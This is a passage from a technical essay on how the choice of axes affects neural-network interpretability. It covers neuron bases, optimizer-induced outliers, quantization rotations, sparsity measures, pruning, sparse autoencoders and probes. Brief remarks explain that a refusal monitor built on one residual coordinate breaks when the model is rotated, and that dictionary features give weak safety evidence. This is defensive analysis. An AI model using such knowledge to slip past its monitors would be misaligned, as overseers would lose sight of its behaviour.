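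A layer without a nonlinearity has no such axes, so rotation should not make its units less interpretable. Godfrey and colleagues repeated the dissection on three ImageNet classifiers. In an ordinary ResNet-50, the number of interpretable units fell with rotation. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the end of each block, it stayed level. In a ConvNeXt, a newer design that also has no activation function at that point, it rose. These results fit the symmetry argument, but the two models without the final activation function had far fewer interpretable units before rotation, so they had fewer to lose.

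In all these tests, the rotation comes after the nonlinearity, and the rest of the network can undo it. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, rotated the values before the nonlinearity, where later layers can't undo it exactly. They took a small classifier with 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, rotated the values entering the first ReLU, froze that layer and retrained everything after it. Then they did the same to the second layer, and so on. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further with each layer. Replacing the same layers with random, untrained ones did similar damage. So the later layers depend on the features that the ReLUs extract along particular axes, and random axes are not an adequate substitute.

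Networks trained from different random starts can still end up with different neurons. Brown and colleagues also trained pairs of such networks and matched up their neurons as closely as possible. The matched neurons were far from perfectly correlated, and making the networks up to 32 times as wide barely improved the match. When they copied just the first two blocks of one network into the other and froze them, the later neurons agreed much more. It seems that the nonlinearity makes the neuron axes special, while the random start and the early layers determine which features end up on them.

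### Architecture, optimizer or neither

Researchers call a set of axes a privileged basis if the architecture or the training process treats them differently from other axes. Neuron axes are usually privileged because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, but an activation function can also act along other axes. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) designed functions that apply tanh along chosen directions, such as 48 directions in a layer of 24 neurons, and trained small autoencoders with these functions to compress and reconstruct images. To locate the activations, Bird swept a cone with a half-angle of about 26 degrees through activation space and measured the share of activation vectors inside it.

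The vectors clustered around the chosen directions, not around the neuron axes. The measured layer had no activation function immediately before it, so the clustering came from the learned weights. To rule out other causes, Bird also left out normalization and regularization and used gradient descent with momentum. This is good evidence, though only from small networks, that the activation function can make neurons special.

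An optimizer can also single out axes. Rotating the axes changes Adam's path but not gradient descent's, because Adam squares each entry of the gradient separately, and squaring doesn't commute with rotation.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) isolated this effect in attention heads. Singh trained copies of a transformer that differed only by a rotation of each head's query and key matrices, which leaves the model's function unchanged. Under gradient descent, the copies stayed equivalent apart from rounding errors. Under Adam, they separated at the first step, about 10,000 times as far as copies that differed by a tiny random disturbance. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56%.

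Singh derives a general test for whether an optimizer commutes with rotations. Gradient descent (with or without momentum), Muon and Shampoo do, while Adam, RMSProp, Lion and Adafactor don't. Adam commutes only with reordering coordinates and flipping their signs.

When neither the architecture nor the optimizer depends on a particular choice of axes, the coordinates can't be special. Suppose a layer can be rotated in any way without changing the function the network can compute, the initial weights are independent normal variables with equal variance, and the optimizer commutes with rotations. Every rotated version of the starting network is then as likely as the original and trains into a rotated version of the same result. A claim about coordinate 17 is therefore exactly as likely to be true as the same claim about a random direction.

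### Which axes are special in a transformer

Given these distinctions, whether individual neurons are special depends on which part of a language model they are in. The table uses the common name MLP (multilayer perceptron) for a transformer's feedforward layer.

| Activations | Changes of axes that the weights can absorb | What can make axes special |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden neurons of an MLP | Reordering, and sign flips in gated layers | The nonlinearity |
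| Values inside an attention head | Any rotation | The optimizer |
| Queries and keys with RoPE | Rotations within each pair of entries | The position encoding fixes the pairs, and the optimizer can single out axes within them |
| Residual stream | Any rotation, once the RMSNorm gains are part of the neighbouring weights | The optimizer, and the gains if they stay separate |

The architecture therefore distinguishes individual neurons in an MLP but not individual entries of a head's value vector. The table lists only rotations for the values, although any invertible matrix would preserve the output. Bento and Seabra point out that only rotations preserve the weight decay penalty, since other invertible matrices change the sum of squared weights.

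The residual stream is the disputed case. In trained models, a few of its coordinates behave very differently from the rest, even though by the argument above none should be special, because layers read from and write to the stream through full matrices.

### Outliers in the residual stream

Tim Dettmers found that in large transformers, certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than those of any other coordinate. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why these large values line up with single coordinates, since a large feature in a random direction would spread over all the coordinates. In their own 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer reached magnitudes above 6.

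Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly activations align with the coordinates using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher if a few entries are extreme. In a vector of 1,280 normally distributed entries, replacing one with the value 20 raises the kurtosis from 3 to about 74. A random rotation spreads that value over all the coordinates, about 0.56 in each, and brings the kurtosis back to about 3. When they rotated the real activations, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3, so the trained coordinates were far from random.

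They then eliminated possible causes:

- LayerNorm depends on the axes, so they replaced it with a version of RMSNorm that has a single gain for all coordinates. The model performed equally well, and the outliers remained.
- Computers store numbers with limited precision, which could favour keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream changed the loss of about 3.02 by less than a new random seed does.
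- Rounding might still matter during training. They trained models that rotate the activations on the way into and out of the stream, so that the stream and the weight matrices use different axes. These models learned as well as the original.

The last experiment also gave the best clue to the cause. When all layers shared one rotation, the activations in the stream had a kurtosis of 3, but the same activations were heavy-tailed in the coordinates of the weight matrices. When every read and write had its own rotation, only small tails remained. The outliers therefore follow the axes in which the optimizer updates the weights, and become large when all layers share those axes. Elhage and colleagues suspected Adam but didn't claim to have proved it.

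Caples and Neuhaus tested the suspicion directly in a forum post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*. They trained a 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum. The excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) passed 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, but they let it run that long, so the difference can't simply mean that the SGD model had learned less.

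Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, found the same pattern in GPT-2 models, with a kurtosis of 140 for Adam, 70 for RMSProp and about 3 for SGD. Their SGD model made the worst predictions, but they added a better control, OrthoAdam, which multiplies gradients by orthogonal matrices before applying Adam's rule. It therefore keeps Adam's speed but works along different axes. OrthoAdam removed the outliers without making the model worse.

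At a larger scale, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens with Muon. Its excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,818.56 for a standard model. They also changed the normalization, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. Taken together, though, the results match what Singh's test predicts, because outliers appear with Adam and RMSProp, which don't commute with rotations, but not with SGD or Muon, which do.

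The axes Adam works in can also affect training speed. *Understanding Adam Requires Better Rotation Dependent Assumptions* (2024) reports that Adam trains transformers less well after their parameter space is rotated, but trains a ResNet-50 about as well as before. Elhage et al. and Kaul et al. saw no such decline with their own rotations, so the effect probably depends on which weights the rotation mixes.

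Apart from the outliers, the coordinates of the residual stream look largely arbitrary. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), features from separately trained copies of a small Pythia model matched much better after a rotation aligned the copies' residual streams.

### Rotating the outliers away

Outliers are a practical problem because engineers often compress models by storing each number in 4 bits, a form of quantization. Quantization rounds each entry to the nearest level on a grid, and the largest entry sets the spacing between levels. If the largest entry is 20 and the grid has 15 evenly spaced levels from −20 to 20, the levels are about 2.9 apart, and every entry smaller than 1.4 in size rounds to zero. If the entries follow a standard normal distribution, about 85% of them round to zero.

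*QuaRot* avoids this by rotating the activations before rounding, using Hadamard matrices, whose entries all have the same magnitude. In a stream of width 4,096, such a matrix turns a single value of 20 into 0.31 or −0.31 in every coordinate. The grid can then be much finer, and only about a fifth of the entries round to zero.

At full precision, all rotations give the same function, but after rounding they don't. Perplexity, the usual score, measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. LLaMA-2 7B has a perplexity of 5.47 at full precision. With 4-bit numbers, this rises to 6.10 after a Hadamard rotation and 7.45 after a random one. Bento and Seabra report a similar contrast when they rotate the values and the MLP activations of a small Qwen model. The rotations left full-precision perplexity at 9.56 but lowered perplexity with 4-bit weights from 27.69 to 16.76,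 compared with the same fine-tuning without rotations.

A safety monitor that relies on a single coordinate can fail when the model is reparameterized. Suppose a developer finds that coordinate 1,076 of the residual stream is large when a model is about to refuse a request, and builds an alarm on it. If another team later rotates the model for compression, the model behaves almost as before, but coordinate 1,076 now contains a mixture of all the original coordinates. An alarm that stores a direction would still work if the team applied the same rotation to that direction.

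Rotation removes the outliers without changing the output. *S2D* (2026), a paper on quantization, lists this among its evidence that extreme magnitudes aren't functionally necessary, but the experiment shows only that the model doesn't need its large component to lie along a coordinate axis. A rotation changes how that component is spread over the coordinates. The activation vector keeps its length, and the component still points in the same direction relative to the weights that multiply it. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether the model needs the component.

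The kurtosis results have the same limitation. A vector with one huge component in a random direction has normally distributed coordinates, so its kurtosis is about 3. A low kurtosis in a model trained with OrthoAdam or Muon therefore doesn't rule out a dominant direction that isn't aligned with a coordinate axis. The share of the activations' variance along their strongest direction would be a better measure of dominance, because rotation doesn't change it.

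### Neurons in language-model circuits

The case for neurons is stronger inside an MLP, and recent results have added to it. For several years, most researchers assumed that the neurons of language models were too muddled to study individually, so they studied learned directions instead. These came mainly from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to reconstruct activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary.

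Arora, Wu and colleagues at Stanford University and the AI research lab Transluce challenge that assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). They looked in Llama 3.1 8B for circuits, small sets of components that account for a behaviour. The behaviour was matching a verb to its subject, as in "The secretaries near the cars have". They scored the model by how strongly it preferred the right verb form to the wrong one.

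A circuit's faithfulness is how much of the preference remains when everything outside the circuit is set to its average activation. Completeness is how much remains when the circuit itself is set to its average and the rest is kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. The components were chosen using 300 pairs of sentences and tested on 40 new pairs.

Earlier work usually treated the coordinates of an MLP's output as its "neurons". Arora and colleagues instead used the hidden activations, just before the output matrix, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They attribute the difference to the nonlinearity, which acts on each hidden activation separately and so makes those axes special, while the output lies in the coordinates of the residual stream. With a better way of estimating each neuron's effect, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores,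 as compact a circuit as those made of sparse-autoencoder features. Hidden activations also outperformed outputs in two Gemma 2 models.

This fits the symmetry account well, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rotation. The model's output matrix turns 14,336 hidden activations into 4,096 numbers, so the two sets of axes differ in number as well as in kind. A test closer to Network Dissection would rotate the hidden activations, undo the rotation in the output matrix, and look for circuits among the rotated coordinates. If neurons are special, those circuits should be much larger than the ones found among neurons.

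Arora and colleagues also examined how the chat version of the model answers questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Their method picked out 257 neurons for this question. They selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Changing the activations of any group except "state" changed the model's top answer in the way the group's label suggests. For instance, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, adjusting one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

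The steering result is the most robust. Arora and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by a chosen factor, so rescaling the neuron beforehand makes no difference. Their label for the neuron, L23/N8079−, ends in a minus sign because the description covers its negative activations. That sign is a convention, since flipping the signs of a neuron's linear branch and its outgoing weights in a gated layer doesn't change the function. Scaling the neuron's activation has the same effect before and after the flip.

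The grouping is weaker evidence, because people chose the 23 neurons partly for their meaningful descriptions. It shows that the 257 neurons include an interpretable set, but not that the typical neuron in a circuit has a clear meaning.

### A special axis need not be a meaningful one

The nonlinearity or Adam can make certain axes special without making them meaningful. The outlier coordinates of the residual stream illustrate this. They stand out by any statistical measure, yet Kaul and colleagues found that the same coordinates were large whatever the input was, and suggest that they correspond to no meaningful feature. However, *S2D* treats the extreme sizes as artefacts of the optimizer but the dominant directions as meaningful, and Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that sparse-autoencoder features align with the outlier coordinates. In either case, a coordinate's high kurtosis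 is not evidence about what it represents.

Bau and colleagues compared units with human concepts, so the rotation tests show more than that the neuron axes are special. But random directions are a weak baseline. Suppose cat pictures give two neurons the activations (1, 0.6) and dog pictures give (0.6, 1). Both neurons respond to both animals. Subtracting 0.6 times the second activation from the first gives 0.64 for cats and 0 for dogs, so this direction detects cats better than either neuron does. In a layer of 256 neurons, the two would still compare well with random directions, each of which mixes in the other 254. A large drop under rotation is therefore compatible with neurons that each mix a few concepts.

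Learned directions are a harder comparison, so the tie between neurons and sparse-autoencoder features is informative. The tie is in circuit size, though, and a small circuit can consist of neurons that nobody can describe. Training can also make neurons easier to interpret. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most of their weights at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. Their circuits often contain neurons, and even residual-stream coordinates, that match natural concepts. Whether a weight is zero depends on the choice of axes, so this constraint makes the residual stream's axes special too.

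A description of a neuron is accurate to the extent that it predicts the neuron's activations. Arora and colleagues use descriptions from an automated procedure in which a language model generated 20 descriptions of each neuron, a second model predicted the neuron's activations from each one, and the description that predicted best was kept. This guards against descriptions that merely sound plausible, but a good score doesn't show that the neuron is special, because some other directions might score just as well.

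Comparing different descriptions of the same neuron can't settle this either. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits a neuron's weights into several channels and describes each using the vocabulary words most associated with it. In selected comparisons judged by a language model, the combined descriptions were often more specific than ones based on the texts that activate the neuron most. Reading weights through the vocabulary also has the advantage of being unaffected by rotations of the residual stream, because the neuron's weights and the word vectors rotate together. But a neuron that needs several channels to describe it may be several units bundled together.

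A direct test would run the same description procedure on neurons, random directions in the same layer and learned directions, then score the descriptions on new text. If neurons beat only the random directions, they are convenient places to look for meaning. They would also have to do at least as well as the learned directions to count as the network's own units of meaning.

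## Sparsity of activations and weights

Many of the learned directions that researchers compare with neurons come from methods designed to find sparsity. A list of numbers is sparse if most of its entries are zero or nearly zero. Sparsity makes a network easier to explain because if only 20 of a layer's 10,000 components are active on some input, a person can read 20 descriptions and ignore the rest. But the entries depend on the choice of axes, so a claim that a network is sparse is incomplete unless it specifies the axes.

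### Measuring sparsity

The simplest measure of sparsity is the number of non-zero entries. It counts 0.0001 and 1,000 the same and provides no useful gradient for optimization, so people often use the sum of the absolute values instead. Another measure divides the vector's Euclidean length by that sum, which gives 1 if only one entry is non-zero and less if more than one is. The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, is 0 if all entries are the same size and approaches 1 for a long vector with a single non-zero entry.

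*Comparing Measures of Sparsity* (Hurley and Rickard, 2008) tests fifteen measures against six requirements, and only the Gini index meets all six. One requirement is that moving part of a large entry to a smaller one should reduce sparsity. The absolute sum fails this, because (0, 1, 3, 5) and (0, 2, 3, 4) both add up to 9. Another requirement is that multiplying every entry by the same positive number should not change the measured sparsity.

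The table adds two changes that matter for neural networks but are not on their list. The ReLU symmetry can multiply each neuron by a different factor, and engineers can rotate the residual stream. The table also shows what happens to each measure when the vector (3, 0) is rotated by 45 degrees to (2.12, 2.12).

| Measure | (3, 0) | (2.12, 2.12) | Reordering | One factor for all entries | A different factor for each entry | Rotation |
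|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of non-zeros | 1 | 2 | survives | survives | survives | fails |
| Sum of absolute values | 3 | 4.24 | survives | fails | fails | fails |
| Length divided by that sum | 1 | 0.71 | survives | survives | fails | fails |
| Gini index | 0.5 | 0 | survives | survives | fails | fails |
| Length | 3 | 3 | survives | fails | fails | survives |

No measure of a single vector's sparsity survives every rotation. A rotation can turn any vector into any other vector of the same length, so a measure that stays the same under every rotation can depend only on length, which doesn't measure sparsity.

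The number of non-zeros is the crudest measure in the table, but the only one that survives all the symmetries of a ReLU layer. It is therefore sound to say that about 5% of a ReLU layer's neurons are active on a typical input. In a gated layer, activations are rarely exactly zero, so people count the ones above a threshold, and that count depends on scale. With a threshold of 0.1, the activations (3, 0.01) have one active neuron. Scaling the second neuron's linear branch up by 100 changes them to (3, 1), which has two active neurons, but the next matrix can cancel the scaling so that the output stays the same.

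A claim about many vectors can survive rotation if it doesn't refer to particular axes. Suppose a layer's activations are always either (2.12, 2.12) or (2.12, −2.12). Neither vector is sparse, but a 45-degree rotation turns them into (0, 3) and (3, 0), which each have one non-zero entry. If the activations were instead spread evenly around a circle of radius 3, their average absolute sum would be 3.82 in every rotated set of axes, so no rotation would make them sparse. Rotating the activations therefore doesn't change whether there are axes that make them sparse.

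### Pruning and the scale of the weights

Pruning sets some of a trained network's weights to zero, which can make the network smaller and faster. Magnitude pruning removes the smallest weights, on the assumption that they matter least. Whether they do depends on how the neurons are scaled. Suppose a network has two ReLU neurons with input weight w and output weight a, one with (w, a) = (10, 0.1) and the other with (0.5, 0.5). At x = 1, the first contributes 1 to the output and the second contributes 0.25, for a total of 1.25. The smallest weight, 0.1, belongs to the neuron that contributes more, and removing it cuts the output to 0.25. Rescaling the first neuron to (1, 1) before pruning doesn't change the function, but it makes the two 0.5s the smallest weights, and removing either one leaves an output of 1. Magnitude pruning can therefore turn two networks that compute the same function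 into networks that compute different ones.

*A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score that avoids this. A weight's score is the part of the path norm that comes from the paths running through it. In the example, both weights of the first neuron score 1 and both weights of the second score 0.25, however the neurons are scaled. Removing a set of weights changes the output by at most the sum of their scores times the larger of 1 and the largest input entry. In the example, removing a weight of 0.5 changes the output at x = 1 by 0.25, which is exactly this limit.

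Gonon and colleagues tested the score on a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet. After pruning, they reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training and retrained them, so the methods differed only in which weights they removed. In some runs, before pruning, they multiplied each channel by 1, 128 or 4,096, chosen at random, and divided by the same number in the next layer. The table gives final test accuracy in per cent. The unpruned network reached 67.7%.

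| Weights removed | Path score, with or without rescaling | Magnitude | Magnitude after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.7 |
| 40% | 68.6 | 68.8 | 63.1 |
| 60% | 67.9 | 68.2 | 57.5 |
| 80% | 66.0 | 66.5 | 15.8 |

Rescaling the network ruins magnitude pruning when many weights are removed, but it doesn't affect the path score. On the network as trained, magnitude pruning does slightly better at every pruning level, so ordinary training seems to leave weights at scales where size is a fair guide to importance. The experiment gives no sign that the path score is better at finding the weights that matter least, except when the network has been rescaled. Like the path norm, the path score doesn't cover attention, and it can be high for two neurons that cancel each other exactly.

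Optimal Brain Damage, an older score that LeCun and colleagues introduced in 1989, has the same invariance in theory. It gives each weight half its squared value times the curvature of the loss in that weight. When rescaling multiplies a weight by c, it divides the curvature by c², so the score stays the same. In a large network, though, it takes less computation to estimate all the curvatures at once from a random vector, and Gonon and colleagues show that this estimate mixes in other entries of the Hessian and breaks the invariance.

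Pruning whole neurons raises the same problem. One method removes the neurons whose activations vary least and replaces each with its average. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) rescaled 256 neurons of a small image classifier by random factors between 0.01 and 100 and compared which half each pruning method kept before and after. The two halves kept by the variance method shared 35% of the neurons that appeared in either, and two random halves would share about a third, so rescaling had erased almost all trace of the original choice. Multiplying each neuron's variance by the squared length of its outgoing weights gives a score that measures the neuron's effect on the output, and this score selected the same half both times.

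Here too, the choice of score mattered much less when nobody had rescaled the network. Asiaee pruned the last feedforward layer of a small vision transformer and retrained it for ten epochs. Every method brought accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points of the original, and removing neurons at random gave the best single result.

### The sparse autoencoder objective

A sparse autoencoder doesn't take the axes as given. It learns its own dictionary of directions, usually many more than the layer has neurons. In the basic version, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) describe in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, an encoder turns the activations h into feature strengths z, and a decoder turns these back into an approximation ĥ:

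z = max(0, Eh + b), ĥ = Dz + c.

Training minimizes

‖h − ĥ‖² + α·Σzᵢ,

where α sets the price of using features. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. Another common version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest entries of z.

The autoencoder is also a small ReLU network, so it has its own scaling symmetry. Making a column of D 100 times as long and the matching entry of z a hundredth as large leaves ĥ unchanged but divides that feature's penalty by 100. Without a further constraint, training could make the penalty arbitrarily small while using every feature. Paulo and Belrose (2025) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that the standard recipe prevents this by fixing every column at length 1.

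Rotating the activations doesn't change the objective if the dictionary is rotated with them. When h becomes Rh, replacing E with ERᵀ, D with RD and c with Rc preserves every feature strength, the length of each column and the length of the error vector. The best dictionary for the rotated activations is therefore the old one rotated, so its features are equivariant. This is an advantage over reading single coordinates of the residual stream.

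A dictionary therefore also has to be converted before anyone uses it on a rotated model. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* applied an autoencoder trained on one Pythia-70M model to others trained from different random starts. At most layers, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. After a fitted rotation, they recovered 85 to 99% of the variance. That fits the argument, but the paper also reports that about 98% of the models' dictionary directions matched with a cosine above 0.5 before any rotation. After a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the best match among a few thousand directions would typically have a cosine below 0.2, so the two findings are hard to reconcile.

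Stretching the activations changes the objective, because the reconstruction error is a squared Euclidean length. Suppose half of a layer's activations are (3, 0) and half are (0, 1), and an autoencoder without biases can learn only one feature. It learns the first axis, which gives an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 4.5 for the second. Now suppose we multiply the second coordinate by 10 and divide it by 10 in the next layer. The network computes the same function, but the activations are now (3, 0) and (0, 10). The error is 50 for the first axis and still 4.5 for the second, so the autoencoder learns the second axis instead.

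It is harder to say how much this matters in practice. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) whitened the activations of two language models, stretching them so that they varied equally in every direction. For basic autoencoders, the accuracy of single-feature classifiers rose from 0.757 to 0.812, while the share of variance recovered fell from 0.813 to 0.772. TopK autoencoders changed by similar amounts. Whitening therefore produced different dictionaries, which were more useful for some purposes. But Sarawatula and Klindt undid the stretch before computing the reconstruction error, so these results come from the sparsity penalty and the course of training in the whitened space. Changing the error itself could have a larger or smaller effect.

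They also suggest replacing the reconstruction error with the loss at the model's output. Substituting ĥ for h has the same effect on the output in every set of coordinates, so this error would stay the same under stretching as well as rotation. But the rule that fixes each column at length 1 would still depend on the stretch.

### Whether the features are unique

Even with the metric fixed, the objective has many local minima, and different training runs can end in different ones. Retraining an autoencoder doesn't change the network it describes, so if its features were the network's own units, a second run should find them again.

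Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of TopK autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, but with different random starting weights. Because the order of features in an autoencoder is arbitrary, they first matched the features of each pair as closely as possible. They counted a feature as shared if the encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. The shared fraction was 42% for autoencoders with 32,768 features on a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% for autoencoders with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine autoencoders trained on the Pythia layer, about 35% of each one's features appeared in none of the other eight.

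Larger dictionaries had less in common with each other than smaller ones did. Dictionary size also changes what counts as one feature. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which several specific features in a large dictionary replaced a single feature in a small one. The researcher therefore partly chooses how finely a network's concepts are divided.

Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders with 16,384 features each on a middle layer of GPT-2, and a given feature reappeared in another run about 75% of the time. Their test was easier to pass, since only the decoder directions had to match, and their dictionaries were smaller. About 52% of features appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% appeared in at most 5%. The stable features accounted for most of the performance in reconstructing activations and predicting the next token, and the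 unstable ones often responded to fragments of words or punctuation. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

The unstable features were concentrated in largely the same part of activation space in every run, one with fewer effective dimensions, so they weren't pure noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data made from 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features lying in a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In a case like this, claims about the plane survive retraining, but not claims about a particular direction within it.

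Stability alone doesn't show that features are real. When an absolute-value penalty replaced TopK, with a similar number of active features, only 0.3% of features were unstable, but the reconstructions recovered 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, returns the same directions on every run, but few people think these directions are a network's units of meaning.

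A better test is whether a measure distinguishes a trained network from an untrained one. Gerasimov and colleagues trained the same autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights and found almost no stable features. Automatic descriptions of the features could still score highly, a problem they say Heap and colleagues had already found in 2025. A random network still passes on information about the latest word in its input, so a feature can have an accurate description even though the network has learned nothing.

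A feature that other runs miss can also have an accurate description. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. The feature matched to it in the second autoencoder had a cosine similarity of only 0.10 with it and responded to single characters inside longer words. The first direction still responds to those citations, but the claim that the dictionary lists all the model's features fails. Some researchers had hoped to use such a list to check safety properties, for example that a model never lies, but finding no feature for lying in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model has none.

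### Training with sparse weights

Researchers can also fix the axes before looking for meaning in them. The OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* did this for language models trained on Python code. After each step of AdamW, the researchers kept the largest entries of each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept fewer entries as training progressed, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models.

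Rotating the residual stream would make almost all of these zeros nonzero and break the rule that the model was trained under. Reordering the coordinates, or rescaling them after training, keeps the same weights at zero. Scale does matter during training, because the rule compares the sizes of weights.

To measure the benefit, the researchers searched each model for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. The circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in a dense one with the same pretraining loss. The circuit for closing strings has 9 connections. One neuron detects quotation marks, another distinguishes single from double ones, and an attention head carries the answer to the end of the string.

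Another circuit counts nested brackets by averaging a bracket signal over all the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, because extra tokens dilute the average. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is the strongest kind of support for an explanation, because the prediction is about outputs, which don't depend on the network's parameterization.

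Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights. They set one weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write up to 100 short rules for where the weight matters. A rule passed if it applied to no more than half of the text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only where the rule didn't apply undid at most 25%. Setting a weight to zero has the same effect however its neuron is scaled, so rescaling can't change the result.

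The table gives the share of non-zero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the rules and then reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Same text | New text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on short stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model, same architecture and stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

In the two story models, which give the fairest comparison, the share of non-zero weights with a short description that held up was about six times as high with sparse training. Even so, at least 85% of the non-zero weights in every model had no such description.

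Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and the OpenAI researchers doubt that they will ever match the most capable models. The researchers have also begun to train sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps that translate between the two sets of activations. Each map works much like a sparse autoencoder, so the same questions about metrics and uniqueness apply to it.

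### Components chosen to be few

Suppose researchers report that a model's refusal of harmful requests uses only 20 features. If the features come from an autoencoder that allows at most 64 active features per token, part of the small number comes from the method. With enough freedom to choose the coordinates, any layer can be made to look sparse. The count also leaves out the size of the dictionary. In a model of width 768, it takes about 12.6 million numbers to specify a dictionary of 16,384 features, and none to specify the neuron axes.

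Sparsity can be evidence about a network when the axes were not chosen to produce it. Arora and colleagues' circuits of about 200 neurons meet this condition because the nonlinearity fixes the neuron axes, so the circuits could easily have needed thousands of neurons. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim defend working with raw weights on similar grounds, arguing that learned components may reflect their own training objective more than the model's computation.

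Sparse autoencoders partly meet the condition. Their training objective limits how many features are active, but not how many of the active ones matter for a particular behaviour. If refusal depends on 5 of the 64 active features, the objective didn't guarantee that result. To find out how much of the result comes from the method, researchers could run the same search on a dictionary of random directions with the same number of active features, and on a second autoencoder trained from another seed.

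A small circuit in a weight-sparse transformer is a fact about how that model works, because the weights that training made sparse are the ones that compute its output. The circuit is much weaker evidence about a dense model that performs the same task. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's results for Pythia-70M also show that selection alone can make weights seem to have simple meanings. When they picked the best of 100 rules and tested it on the same text, 12% of the weights seemed to have a simple meaning, but nearly all of those meanings disappeared on new text.

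## Directions, angles and similarity

Researchers often want a single direction from a model's activations rather than a whole dictionary, for example to detect whether a language model is about to refuse a request, or to make it refuse. Both kinds of direction are lists of numbers of the same length, and code often treats them alike. But when the coordinates of the activations change, the two lists have to change in opposite ways.

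### Adding a direction and reading one

A steering vector v is a list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations h to change its behavior. One common method for finding v, difference in means, takes the average activation on requests the model refuses and subtracts the average on requests it answers. A linear probe is a list of weights w used to compute a score from the activations, wᵀh, often plus a constant. Researchers train the probe so that the score separates categories such as true and false statements.

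Suppose an engineer replaces h with Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, and undoes A in the next layer. The steered activations h + v become Ah + Av, so the steering vector v becomes Av. The probe w has to give the same score as before, so it becomes A⁻ᵀw, where A⁻ᵀ is the inverse transpose of A, because (A⁻ᵀw)ᵀAh = wᵀh.

If A multiplies the second coordinate by 10, a steering vector (1, 1) becomes (1, 10) and a probe (1, 1) becomes (1, 0.1). Adding the steering vector still raises the probe's score by 2 (1 × 1 + 10 × 0.1). Every invertible linear map preserves this effect, so claims about it survive. But the cosine of the angle between the probe and the steering vector falls from 1 to 0.20, so the claim that they point the same way does not survive.

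Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule for turning probes into steering vectors works consistently under all invertible matrices. Converting one into the other requires a metric. This is easy to miss when considering only rotations, because a rotation equals its own inverse transpose, so probes and steering vectors transform in the same way.

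A good probe can be a poor steering vector. If the activations for two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance Σ and means that differ by Δ, the best linear probe is proportional to Σ⁻¹Δ, while difference in means gives Δ. The probe gives more weight to directions with little noise, whether or not later layers use them. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) reports that trained probes do pick up directions with little effect on later computation. Restricting the probes to directions with a large effect made them much better for steering, especially in early and middle layers, and they still detected the concepts nearly as well.

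### How far cosines can move

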